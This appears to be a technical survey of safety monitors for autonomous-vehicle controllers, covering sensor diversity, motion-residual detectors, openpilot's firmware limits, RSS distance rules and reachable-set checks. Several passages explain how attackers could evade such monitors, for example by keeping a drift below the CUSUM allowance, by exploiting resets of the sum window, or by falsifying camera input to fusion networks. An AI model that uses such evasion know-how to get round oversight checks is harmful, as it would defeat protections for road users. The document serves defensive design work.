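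Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a small number examined sensor fusion. Still, the existing physical tests show that a monitor is not safe from attack merely because it uses radar while the controller uses a camera. Quinonez and colleagues state that their own detector requires at least one combination of sensor and actuator to still reveal the anomaly, and they leave attacks that compromise all the sensors out of scope.

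Sensors of different types protect much better against a controller's ordinary mistakes than against an attacker who has studied both systems. An object that hides a car from camera, lidar and radar together is unlikely to end up on the road by chance. Glare, mud and hard-to-recognise vehicles are everyday problems, but glare has little effect on radar.

### Withholding a sensor or fusing them all

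If the controller uses every sensor on the car, no sensor is left for the monitor alone, but withholding one from the controller may make it drive worse.

Weast argues for building two separate channels, one that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar alone. A single channel that combines all the sensors works well as long as every sensor does, but mud on the front camera or radar errors caused by metal plates can leave it without an accurate model of the road. Intel's subsidiary Mobileye has pursued the two-channel design. Electronics360, a trade publication, describes Mobileye's cameras as the backbone of the system and the radar and lidar as a backup with its own model of the surroundings. The drawback is that each channel has to be good enough to drive without the other, which is much harder than contributing to a joint result.

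Fusion is nevertheless the more common choice. Cameras capture detail but measure distance poorly, lidar measures distance but not surface markings, and radar measures speed but produces sparse data, so each can make up for what the others lack. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) attacked fusion detectors based on neural networks through the camera alone, even though the camera is supposed to matter less than lidar. They acknowledge that these detectors perform exceptionally well and that many regard them as a general defence against attack.

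A fused network can depend heavily on one of its inputs. When Cui and colleagues altered only the camera data, one detector's average confidence score for a cone fell from 0.54 to 0.05, although the unaltered lidar data still showed the cone. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor influenced the result in several fusion systems. In one, the camera accounted for 72% of the influence, lidar for 19% and radar for 9%. In another, which instead merged finished detections, the shares were nearly equal.

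These figures suggest that if a controller makes little use of its radar, the designer could ease the conflict by giving the radar to the monitor, and the controller may drive almost as well. However, the estimates measure how far an attack on each sensor shifts the controller's output, not how well the controller would drive without that sensor. To find out, the designer would have to retrain the controller without the radar and compare the two versions.

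As a compromise, the controller and the monitor can both use the radar but process its data separately. Suppose the radar detects the stopped car correctly, but the fused network ignores it because the camera image looks clear. A monitor that applies a simple distance rule to the raw radar data will catch that mistake, but not one caused by a faulty or falsified radar reading. Sharing the sensor is therefore reasonable if most of the controller's errors arise inside the network, but a poor choice if attacks or sensor faults are the main concern.

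A simple calculation can help decide whether to withhold a sensor from the controller. Suppose a controller that uses every sensor fails once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor misses 20% of those failures because it shares the controller's sensors. The car is then unprotected once in 5,000 demands. If withholding the radar makes the controller fail 20% more often but the monitor now misses only 5% of the failures, the car is unprotected about once in 17,000 demands, even though its controller is worse. With these invented numbers, the controller would have to fail four times as often before withholding the radar no longer reduced unprotected failures. The calculation leaves out the risk from the additional interventions, since every failure that the monitor catches still leads to sudden braking or a switch to another controller in traffic.

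## Checking that the vehicle responded as commanded

Sensors that measure only the car's own motion cannot reveal a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead, but they can show whether the car accelerated, braked or turned as the controller commanded. Researchers have developed this check further than any other plausibility check. It has six steps:

1. Describe the vehicle's motion with equations.
2. Fit the unknown numbers in those equations to recorded drives.
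3. Predict the next sensor reading from the car's present state and the command.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual.
5. Accumulate the residuals over time.
6. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Engineers finish the modelling and fitting before the monitor goes into service. The monitor then repeats the remaining steps for each new reading, typically several times a second.

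### Predicting the next reading

A common choice of equations is the bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. Quinonez and colleagues use this version for ground vehicles in their detector, SAVIOR:

$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_r+l_f}\tan\delta\right)$$

$$\dot x = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \quad \dot y = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \quad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \quad \dot v = a$$

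The equations describe how the position $(x, y)$, the heading $\psi$ and the speed $v$ change, given the steering angle $\delta$ and the acceleration $a$ as inputs. A dot marks a rate of change. The car's centre of gravity is a distance $l_f$ from the front axle and $l_r$ from the rear axle, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of gravity moves.

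For a car travelling at 20 m/s, with both lengths equal to 1.35 m and a steering angle of 0.02 radians (a little over one degree), the model gives a $\beta$ of 0.01 radians and a rate of turn of 0.148 radians per second, or about 8.5 degrees per second. If the gyroscope reads 8.4 degrees per second, the car is turning as commanded, but if it reads 4, something is wrong with the steering, the tyres or the gyroscope.

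The equations are the same for every car, but the numbers in them differ. For a drone, the unknowns include its mass, its moments of inertia and the thrust of its rotors. Quinonez and colleagues find them by least squares:

$$\min_P \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(H_t(P, U_t) - Y_t\big)^2$$

Here $U_t$ is the command recorded at time $t$, $Y_t$ is the measured reading, and $H_t$ is the reading that the equations produce with the parameters $P$. The best parameters minimize the sum of the squared errors. Quinonez and colleagues argue against training a neural network on the same recordings instead, because it might learn motions that the real vehicle cannot make, and its alarms would give little indication of the cause.

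Sensor readings are noisy, so SAVIOR uses an extended Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with the latest measurements to estimate the vehicle's current state. Each new prediction starts from this estimate, which keeps small model errors from building up over the drive.

### Accumulating the residuals

A single large residual may only mean that the car hit a pothole, while a small one that persists may indicate a fault. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, handles both with one running total:

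$$S(k+1) = \max\big(0,\; S(k) + |r(k)| - b\big)$$

The total $S$ starts at zero. At each reading, the monitor adds the size of the residual $r(k)$ and subtracts an allowance $b$, which covers ordinary noise and model error. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long stretch of small residuals does not delay the detection of a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

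Suppose the monitor checks the car's position ten times a second, with $b$ = 0.05 m and $\tau$ = 0.5 m. A steady residual of 0.15 m adds 0.10 m per reading. After five readings the total equals the threshold, and the sixth reading exceeds it and raises the alarm.

| Steady residual | Net change per reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m | −0.01 m, so the total stays at zero | Never |
| 0.15 m | +0.10 m | Sixth reading |
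| 0.30 m | +0.25 m | Third reading |
| 0.60 m | +0.55 m | First reading |

A pothole that causes one residual of 0.4 m raises the total to 0.35 m. If the next seven residuals are zero, the total returns to zero without triggering an alarm.

Because of the allowance, a real deviation of 0.04 m can go undetected for the whole journey, as the top row shows. Quinonez and colleagues also worked out how far an attacker who knows the settings could exploit this allowance.

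### SAVIOR and control invariants

SAVIOR built on *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which modelled the vehicle and its control algorithm together. The paper's "control invariants" are equations that predict how the vehicle will move when it receives a target, such as a turn of 30 degrees. The researchers applied the method to eleven vehicles, including drones and ground rovers. It detected falsified sensor readings, falsified actuator signals and corrupted control parameters, with no false alarms in normal operation.

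Choi and colleagues used linear equations and summed the residuals over a fixed time window, then reset the total to zero. The window keeps brief disturbances such as gusts from causing alarms, but the reset can also discard evidence of a fault. Suppose a window holds ten readings and the alarm threshold is 0.8 m. A residual of 0.15 m that lasts for eight readings adds up to 1.2 m within one window and raises an alarm. If the reset comes halfway through, each window's total is only 0.6 m and the fault goes undetected. With the settings in the table, CUSUM would raise an alarm at the fault's sixth reading, regardless of when the fault began.

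SAVIOR, by Quinonez and colleagues, replaced both parts, using nonlinear equations and CUSUM. They tested it on an Intel Aero drone, in a drone simulator and on a model car built on a rally-car chassis. It raised an alarm 0.2 s after the drone's satellite position was falsified. On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, whereas the method of Choi and colleagues reached a similar detection rate only with about 40% false alarms. SAVIOR also did better on the model car.

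SAVIOR clearly did better in the comparison, but Quinonez and colleagues ran the older method themselves and tried only one window length, three seconds. They also changed the equations and the accumulation rule together, so we cannot tell from the detection rates how much each change contributed. The monitor used little processor time, about 5% on the drone and about 2% on the car.

### Hills, slippery roads and slow brakes

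In simulation, wind caused SAVIOR to raise a false alarm. A gust made the drone's controller adjust the rotors to hold its course, but the motion model did not include wind, so its predictions no longer matched the drone's motion. Adding a simulated wind sensor to the model solved the problem.

Cars face similar disturbances, and the bicycle model also assumes that the steering and brakes respond instantly. Suppose the controller commands braking at 6 m/s², and the brakes build up force gradually, with a time constant of 0.3 s. The bicycle model predicts that the car will lose 0.6 m/s in the first tenth of a second, but it will lose only about 0.09 m/s. Every hard stop would produce a large residual even when the brakes are working properly.

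*Beyond Planning* (2026) uses a more realistic vehicle model to train an end-to-end driving controller. The model limits how quickly the steering, throttle and brakes can change, delays the response of the powertrain and brakes, and accounts for road slope and locked wheels. A monitor that has to judge braking within a few tenths of a second needs much of the same detail. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead combines a mathematical vehicle model with machine learning to capture variations in normal operation. It warns that an inaccurate model of normal behaviour can cause many false alarms or missed attacks.

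Some of the necessary information may be missing altogether. Production cars rarely put wheel torque or brake torque on the network, and they may have no sensor for the road's slope or the vehicle's mass. Chen and colleagues designed their detector, CADD, for such cars. It estimates the slope in four ways and compares the answers:

- from the pedal positions, by comparing the acceleration they should produce on a flat road with the measured acceleration
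- from the engine torque and gear, in the same way
- from the vertical acceleration, since a tilted car registers slightly less of gravity along its own vertical axis
- from satellite altitude or a map.

If the pedal position should give 1.5 m/s² on the flat but the car accelerates at only 1.0 m/s², a slope of about 3 degrees would explain the difference. If the other three estimates are also close to 3 degrees, the car is behaving normally.

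If the estimates disagree, CADD checks whether a heavy load or tyre slip could explain the disagreement before raising an alarm. A heavy load makes the pedal and torque estimates too high by matching amounts, while the other two remain correct. The load should not change during a trip, so CADD accepts load as the explanation only if the implied mass stays constant. Tyre slip also distorts the pedal and torque estimates, but the acceleration then stays level even when the driver presses the pedal harder. If neither explanation fits, CADD reports an anomaly and looks for the estimate that differs from the others. With estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6 degrees and a tolerance of 2 degrees, it would trace the anomaly to the data used for the 6-degree estimate.

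Chen and colleagues report recall (the share of anomalies detected) above 96% and false positives below 0.5% in more than 87,000 test cases. Both rates come from simulation and depend on a long wait.

| Test | Deviation in acceleration | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drives, slope from satellite altitude | 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) | Over 80% | About 6% |
| Simulation with a more accurate slope | 0.07 g (0.7 m/s²) | 97% | 4.5% |
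| The same simulation, alarm only after 50 detections in a row | 0.07 g (0.7 m/s²) | 96% | 0.5% |

The percentages refer to individual readings. At ten readings a second, 50 detections take five seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m. Even without that wait, CADD took 1.6 s on average to detect the 0.3 g deviation in the data from real drives. In that time, the car approaching a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead would have covered 32 m.

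Chen and colleagues describe CADD as an early warning system, "not for real-time defense", that tells owners to have the vehicle inspected. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most work in this field keeps detection separate from control. A manufacturer with access to brake pressure and wheel torque could probably build a faster check than CADD, because it would have to infer less.

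### Learning the vehicle's response from data

In *Context-aware Intrusion Detection in Automotive Control Systems*, Wasicek, Pesé and colleagues trained a neural network on a car's normal operation instead of writing equations. They recorded ten signals from the diagnostic port of a 2015 passenger car, including vehicle speed, engine speed, throttle position and fuel rate. They then fitted a commercial tuning device that alters the engine's fuel mixture and timing. Its vendor says it increases power and torque by up to 20%. Three people drove the car with and without the device.

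The detector summarises the signals over two-second windows. A neural network with a narrow middle layer compresses each summary and tries to reconstruct it. Because the network has learned only the relationships between signals in the normal car, it should reconstruct unusual combinations poorly, so the size of the error is used as an anomaly score. On average, the largest of three networks scored the tuned car six to eight times as high as normal driving, while the smallest scored it only about 1.5 times as high.

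This is a useful test because it used a real car with a physical change to its engine. But the scores also varied greatly in normal driving. In one set of results, normal drives held out of the training data scored on average about 400 times as high as the training drives, a much larger difference than the tuning caused. A few extreme windows probably account for much of that difference. One short recording of the tuned car scored below the normal car's average, so the detector missed the change. Wasicek and colleagues did not test slippery roads, older vehicles or other models of car, and their detector could not identify what was wrong.

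Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in PID-Piper, an earlier detector that predicts vehicle behaviour with a recurrent neural network. To match CADD's detection rate in simulation, they had to make PID-Piper so sensitive that it flagged more than 90% of normal readings. Extra training on ten different slopes reduced this only to 67%. PID-Piper was at a disadvantage because they had withheld detailed measurements that production cars do not usually share, but a monitor in such a car would also lack them. The physical model had an advantage because it could calculate the effect of a slope missing from the training drives.

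### Model-based detection for trucks

Physical models are easier to apply to heavy trucks than to cars, because the J1939 standard for truck networks publishes the meaning of many messages that car manufacturers keep secret. Jichici, Berdich and colleagues, in *Control System Level Intrusion Detection on J1939 Heavy-Duty Vehicle Buses*, simulated a truck's network and control systems and used CUSUM to check four signals. They predicted the truck's speed from its shaft's rotation, and the distance travelled from its speed. They had no physical equations for engine speed and torque, so they used tables of typical values for each gear and acceleration.

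Detection was almost perfect for speed and distance, as expected, because the simulation converts shaft rotation into road speed by a fixed factor. In a real truck, tyre wear and wheel slip alter that factor. The results for engine speed and torque are a better guide to how a check performs with an imperfect model. The detector missed 17% to 22% of random falsifications of these signals, but caught nearly all of the larger, systematic ones. Almost all the false alarms came from gear changes, when engine speed and torque jump in ways the tables did not capture. Jichici and colleagues suggest ignoring abrupt changes during a gear change, but falsified values could then also go undetected for that brief period.

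The check needs very little computing power. One update took 39 microseconds on a basic automotive processor and at most 1.3 microseconds on faster ones, so a receiving ECU could run it on each message and block a false value before using it. Three standard machine-learning classifiers missed at least 98% of the falsifications that added a fixed or slowly growing error to the engine speed. Jichici and colleagues trained these classifiers on only a fifth of the recorded traffic, so more data might improve their results.

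### What carries over to a learned controller

SAVIOR's motion model takes the steering angle and acceleration as inputs and does not represent how the driver or controller chose them. The check therefore needs no change when a neural network replaces a human driver or a written control law. CADD needs no change either.

Control invariants are harder to apply to a learned controller because their equations include the control algorithm. If a neural network replaces that algorithm, the equations no longer describe the system, and there may be no simple equations that do. Control invariants could still be useful where the network outputs only a path and a conventional tracking controller follows it. Engineers could then treat the path as the target and model the tracking controller and the vehicle together.

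The check can also reveal differences between the car and the conditions in which the network learned to drive. In *Beyond Planning*, the controller learns during training to adapt its commands to the vehicle model. If the real car's brakes later become weaker than the model's, the controller may brake too gently or too late. A monitor that compares commanded and measured braking can detect the change if the difference exceeds its allowance.

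A wrong command passes this check if the vehicle executes it correctly. When the car accelerates towards the stopped vehicle as commanded, the residual stays near zero until the collision. The monitor's coverage, meaning the share of the controller's crashes that it prevents, is therefore zero for such errors, however well it detects faulty brakes or false speed readings.

### When a falsified camera image leaves a residual

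Quinonez and colleagues used a motion check, SAVIOR, to catch a falsified camera image. Their model car followed a line on the ground. Software measured the distance to the line in each image, and a simple controller steered to reduce it. About 3.6 s into the run, they substituted a false image that shifted the line's apparent position by 0.5 m. The controller steered to correct this false error, and the car drifted away from the real line. SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 s.

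It could do so because the model predicted the distance to the line, among other readings. The monitor can calculate from the speed and steering angle how far the car should move sideways between two images. A car that is driving almost straight ahead cannot suddenly be half a metre further from the line. The steering worked properly, so the residual came from the conflict between the car's motion and the camera measurement. An accidental error could produce the same residual, for example if lane-detection software suddenly misidentified a crack in the road as the lane marking.

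A gradual change is much harder to detect. If the false line moves by only a few millimetres from one image to the next, each residual may stay below the allowance. Quinonez and colleagues compare their test to attacks that place stickers on the road to lead a car out of its lane, but stickers could produce a weaker signal than a substituted image. A line of stickers is already on the road when it comes into view, and its apparent position then changes with the car's steering as a real line's would.

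The check also needs a camera measurement that the motion model can predict. A network that converts images directly into steering commands may never calculate the distance to a lane line, so the monitor would need its own lane-detection software. If a manipulated image hides the stopped car from the start, the camera software never reports a distance to compare with a prediction, so the monitor raises no alarm as the controlled vehicle accelerates.

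## Checking the command against limits and surroundings before it is carried out

A car that accelerates towards a stopped vehicle exactly as commanded leaves no residual, so a monitor can prevent that crash only by checking the command before the motor carries it out. The simplest test compares the commanded value with a fixed limit. A more demanding test uses measurements of the surroundings to check whether the command is in the safe set, which contains the commands that keep the car within stated safety limits at that moment.

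### Fixed limits in openpilot

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 300 car models. A neural network plans the car's path from camera images, and the software turns that path into steering and speed commands. The commands reach the CAN bus through a separate board, the panda, which runs its own safety firmware.

comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, gives two main requirements in *Safety*. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. And the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

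For the first requirement, the firmware keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". comma.ai describes how it works in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* and in the documentation of *opendbc*, the project that contains the firmware:

1. The board starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode.
2. The driver turns on cruise control, which sets the variable to true. Until then, the firmware blocks control messages.
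3. While the variable is true, the firmware lets control messages through if they respect its limits.
4. The driver presses the brake or cancels cruise control. The variable becomes false, and the firmware blocks control messages again, whatever the network's output is.

The second requirement is to limit the size of a command and how fast it can change. On General Motors cars, for example, openpilot caps its steering request at 300 units, in line with the manufacturer's limit of 3 newton metres. It sends about 33 requests a second, and each can exceed the previous one by at most 10 units, so the torque takes at least 0.9 s to rise from zero to the maximum. For speed control, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firmware blocks requests to accelerate at more than 2 m/s² or brake at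 more than 3.5 m/s².

None of these limits depends on the neural network, so comma.ai lets users change the network as long as they leave the safety code unchanged. The company's automated tests run every line of that code and cover each supported car variant. Fixed limits are attractive mainly because they are simple enough to test this thoroughly.

### What fixed limits let through

The command to accelerate at 1 m/s² towards the stopped car passes because it is well within the firmware's limits. The correct command would fail, because stopping within 40 m from 20 m/s requires braking at 5 m/s² and the firmware allows only 3.5 m/s². Braking at that limit, the car would still hit the stopped car at about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

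openpilot can accept this because it relies on an attentive driver. comma.ai writes that doing nothing is always a safe option in such a system, since the driver is there to brake. A car without a driver would need the harder braking, and a monitor that capped it at 3.5 m/s² would cause crashes.

Steering errors leave even an attentive driver little time. comma.ai states that, at the limits it follows, 0.9 s of maximum actuation moves the car 1 m sideways. Chen, Xiao and colleagues assume an average reaction time of 2.5 s, based on government guidelines. If the sideways acceleration stayed constant, the car would move 7.7 m in that time, about two lanes. Drivers with their hands on the wheel would probably react sooner. The simulations fed openpilot false distances and road curvatures. Steering errors were particularly hard to counter, but very alert drivers prevented noticeably more of the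 resulting accidents.

The simulations also included automatic emergency braking, which accounts for the surroundings in a simple way. It divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes fully when that time falls below the car's speed (in m/s) divided by 9.8. For the car 40 m from the stopped vehicle, the time to collision is 2.0 s and the threshold is 2.04 s, so the system would brake fully. In some cars, emergency braking takes the gap from the same network as the cruise control, so Chen, Xiao and colleagues stress that it needs its own sensor.

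In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose AI models, which were probably never trained to drive, try to steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course marked with cones. The models chose the steering and a speed of up to 3.5 m/s, and openpilot's own limits were the only ones on the steering. In eleven attempts, one model finished the course once, and eight attempts ended at or before the first turn. The limits restricted how sharply the car moved but took no account of the cones, so they did not stop it from driving smoothly off the course.

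A designer also has to choose between rejecting a command outside the limits and clamping it, that is, replacing it with the nearest permitted value. Ramabadran and colleagues started with rejection. In one test, the car rolled 2.4 m while the model was still planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the chosen path. They switched to clamping, which works well for an excessive steering request. Clamping makes less sense for the car approaching the stopped vehicle, where the nearest safe value to an acceleration of 1 m/s² is hard braking, because a monitor that makes this change is in effect driving the car.

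### The safe distance to the car ahead

To reject the command for the right reason, the monitor needs a rule that relates speed to distance. The best-known one is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive. This suits a monitor, which has to judge manoeuvres that the controller has chosen.

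For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \,\right]_+$$

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, the one the monitor protects.
- $v_f$ is the speed of the front car.
- $\rho$ is the response time, after which the rear car is braking.
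- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the rear car can accelerate during the response time.
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least it will brake afterwards.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.
- The brackets with the plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking.

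For the car approaching the stopped vehicle, $v_r$ is 20 m/s and $v_f$ is zero. With a response time of 0.3 s, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², the terms are

$$6.0 + 0.045 + \frac{20.3^2}{12} - 0 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

The actual gap is 40 m, so the command fails the check. If the car accelerated for another 0.3 s and then braked at 6 m/s², it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 2 m/s. If it braked at that rate immediately, it would stop with almost 7 m to spare.

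The proof that this rule prevents collisions works by induction. While the gap is at least $d_{\min}$, the rear car can use its whole response time and still stop without hitting the front car. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it cannot hit the front car while it does so. The same argument then applies again. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

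Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that a car can apply the rules to each road user separately and then follow the strictest result. This keeps the amount of computation low in heavy traffic. For oncoming cars, the rule adds both cars' stopping distances. Two cars that approach each other at 20 m/s, with the values used above, would need 80.8 m between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, covers both directions of travel.

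### A range error of one metre

The car fails the test by only 0.4 m, so a small measurement error can change the result. If the radar reads 41 m when the gap is 40 m, the command wrongly passes. If it reads 40 m when the gap is 41 m, the monitor rejects a command that the rule would allow.

Because a monitor repeats the check many times a second, a radar that always reads 1 m too far delays the intervention by only 0.05 s, the time the car takes to cover 1 m. In the worst case, where every other assumption in the formula is only just met, the car still hits the stopped vehicle at about 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). The designer can prevent this by subtracting the largest expected error from each reading. With an allowance of 1 m, a reading would have to be at least 41.4 m for the command to pass.

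Other inputs have a larger effect. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Required gap | Verdict at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | Fails |
| Own speed measured 0.5 m/s too low | 38.6 m | Passes |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 45.1 m | Fails |
| Braking at 7 m/s² | 35.5 m | Passes |
| Braking at 4 m/s², as on a wet road | 57.6 m | Fails |
| Front car also at 20 m/s, braking at up to 8 m/s² | 15.4 m | Passes |

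The assumed deceleration matters most. A monitor that is set for 6 m/s² when the road allows only 4 m/s² will intervene 17 m too late, however accurate its radar is. The assumed response time of 0.3 s is also optimistic. If brake force builds up with a time constant of 0.3 s, it lengthens the stopping distance about as much as a 0.3 s delay, which leaves no time for the radar measurement or the calculation.

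### Where other road users could be

A distance rule for a single lane does not cover a cyclist who might swerve or a car that might turn across the road. For these cases, a monitor can compute a reachable set, which contains all the places another road user could be at a given time. If the sets are correct and the planned path keeps the controlled vehicle out of all of them, no collision can occur.

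Reachable sets grow quickly. If a car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, after one second it could be up to 4 m from where it would have been at constant velocity, and after three seconds up to 36 m, which is wider than most roads. The monitor also has to predict several seconds ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the time needed to stop as its prediction horizon and assumes gentle braking at 4 m/s², so the horizon for a car at 20 m/s would be five seconds.

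That method accepts a new path only if the car can still carry out a verified emergency manoeuvre at the next step. If a path fails, the planner moves the intended acceleration closer to that of the emergency manoeuvre until the path passes. If no path passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it verified one step earlier. The car therefore always has a safe way to stop, provided the sets contain everything that could get in its way, including vehicles hidden behind a building or beyond the sensors' range.

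Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*, tried to make the sets smaller without missing real dangers. The researchers, from NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Southern California, point out that a worst-case set includes a car that is waiting at a red light and suddenly drives through it. Their method, FORCE-OPT, has four steps:

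1. A neural network trained on recorded traffic predicts several possible movements for each road user, with a probability distribution for each.
2. An optimisation program finds the smallest region that contains the desired share of the probability.
3. A calibration step compares the regions with 35,220 recorded cases and enlarges them until they contain the real positions about 95% of the time. This technique is called conformal prediction.
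4. The monitor rejects the plan if it enters any of the enlarged regions.

In some versions, the monitor also compares recent predictions with what the road users did. If the predictions were poor, it enlarges the regions or switches to a more cautious set.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained the predictor on traffic in Singapore and tested the method there and in Boston. The recordings contained no unsafe driving, so the researchers created unsafe examples by altering the car's path until it met another vehicle.

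| Method | False alarms, Singapore | Missed dangers, Singapore | False alarms, Boston | Missed dangers, Boston | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor without calibration | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 51.9% | 0.001 s |
| FORCE-OPT | 8.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 0.022 s |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to a more cautious set after poor predictions | 13.4% | 0% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 0.210 s |
| Worst-case set without a predictor | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% | 0.056 s |

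The worst-case set missed no dangers but would have rejected almost half of the safe plans. The uncalibrated predictor rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed a third of the dangers in the city it was trained on and half of them in the other city. FORCE-OPT was a clear improvement on both, but in Boston it missed about one danger in eight unless it could switch to the more cautious set. The version that could switch took 0.21 s per check, during which the car in the example would travel 4 m.

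The zero miss rates in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests seem to have included few unsafe cases. All the miss rates are multiples of 1/33 in Singapore and 1/54 in Boston, which suggests about 33 and 54 unsafe cases. A method that misses none of 33 could still have a true miss rate of several per cent. FORCE-OPT's regions contained the real path 90% of the time in both cities, short of the 95% target.

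The false-alarm rate is a bigger obstacle to putting such a monitor in control of a car. A rate of 8.6% means the monitor rejects about one safe plan in twelve, and the car makes several plans a second. FORCE-OPT also treats each road user separately, so it does not account for how they react to one another. The recordings came with expert labels, but a monitor on the road would first have to find the other road users with its own sensors.

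*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces the geometric test with a learned judgement. It draws the planned path onto an image of the scene and has a vision-language model classify the path as safe or unsafe. Conformal prediction then adjusts the answer to the type of scene to keep the chance of missing an unsafe path low. The method works with any planner, but its guarantee of a low miss rate depends on new scenes resembling those used for calibration. An image that misleads the controller might also mislead the monitor.

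### Verifying planned paths in real time

Online verification checks each planned path while the car is driving, before the tracking controller follows it. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) run this check on a separate real-time processor. It treats the planner as a black box and evaluates only the path, a series of future positions with speeds, accelerations and headings. It also needs the car's current position and heading, and data on surrounding objects.

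The check tests whether the car could physically follow the path. For example, the curvature must not exceed $\tan(\delta_{\max})/L$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest steering angle and $L$ is the distance between the axles. Similar limits apply to acceleration and to how fast the curvature changes. The check also scores the path on how far it strays from a reference route and how uncomfortable it would be.

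The monitor also treats it as a fault if no new path arrives within a set time, because a car following an outdated path cannot respond to new dangers. Fixed limits on individual commands would miss this fault if the last command was within those limits.

On the real-time processor, checks took 1.10 ms on average and never more than 1.20 ms in 800 trials. An ordinary high-performance computer was faster on average, at 0.17 ms, but its slowest check took 1.53 ms. Moller and colleagues prefer the real-time processor because its timing is more predictable.

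These results show that the check is fast enough, but give little evidence of how many crashes it would prevent. The researchers used prerecorded paths, and the monitor did not yet test for obstacles because the processor had too little computing power for a full collision check. A path that accelerates straight towards the stopped car would be physically possible and could follow the reference route perfectly, so this version would accept it. The planned obstacle check would take its list of objects from the main driving software, so it would miss any object that software had missed.

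### What developers say they use

Several developers now describe checks of this kind, but few publish evidence of how well they work. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who leads onboard autonomy at General Motors, describes the company's "guardrails" for automated driving. These act directly on the trajectories that a learned system generates, and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal presents them as part of a broader design that should be easier to inspect and validate than a purely end-to-end system.

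The article gives no limits, false-alarm rates or test results for the guardrails. The guardrails can use the same tracks and maps from the perception software as the trajectory generator, a dependence that a monitor should avoid. Both rely on shared encoders, the networks that process the raw sensor data. If the encoders miss the stopped car, the guardrails may not flag a command to accelerate towards it. General Motors may have separate checks that the article leaves out, but the article does not show that the guardrails are independent.

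NVIDIA has published more detail, though mostly about testing. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes tools that analyse recorded and simulated drives. Some of these tools use reachability calculations to identify which obstacles matter for safety. These calculations are conservative, and people then review the flagged events to separate real failures from false alarms. A monitor in a moving car cannot wait for that review, so the tools are not evidence that the same calculations would work as a runtime check.

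One example requirement in the document allows an emergency braking system one unnecessary intervention at high speed in 10,000 hours, which gives a sense of how rare false alarms have to be. Topan and colleagues also report that TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, assessed the safety planning for NVIDIA's driverless system. The assessment covered NVIDIA's processes and test strategy but did not measure how often a monitor prevents crashes.

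Mobileye published the RSS formulas and their proofs, so anyone can check the mathematics. The proofs do not show how accurately a particular car measures the gap or how hard it can brake on a wet road. openpilot's safety code and tests are also public, but the code covers only fixed limits. In 2026, Guan and colleagues still listed runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

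### Advantages and costs of the safe set

A monitor based on a safe set does not need a model of the controller's normal behaviour. It accepts every manoeuvre in the set, so it raises no alarm when a learned controller picks one valid option over another. The developer can also retrain the network without changing the monitor, as long as the car and its brakes stay the same.

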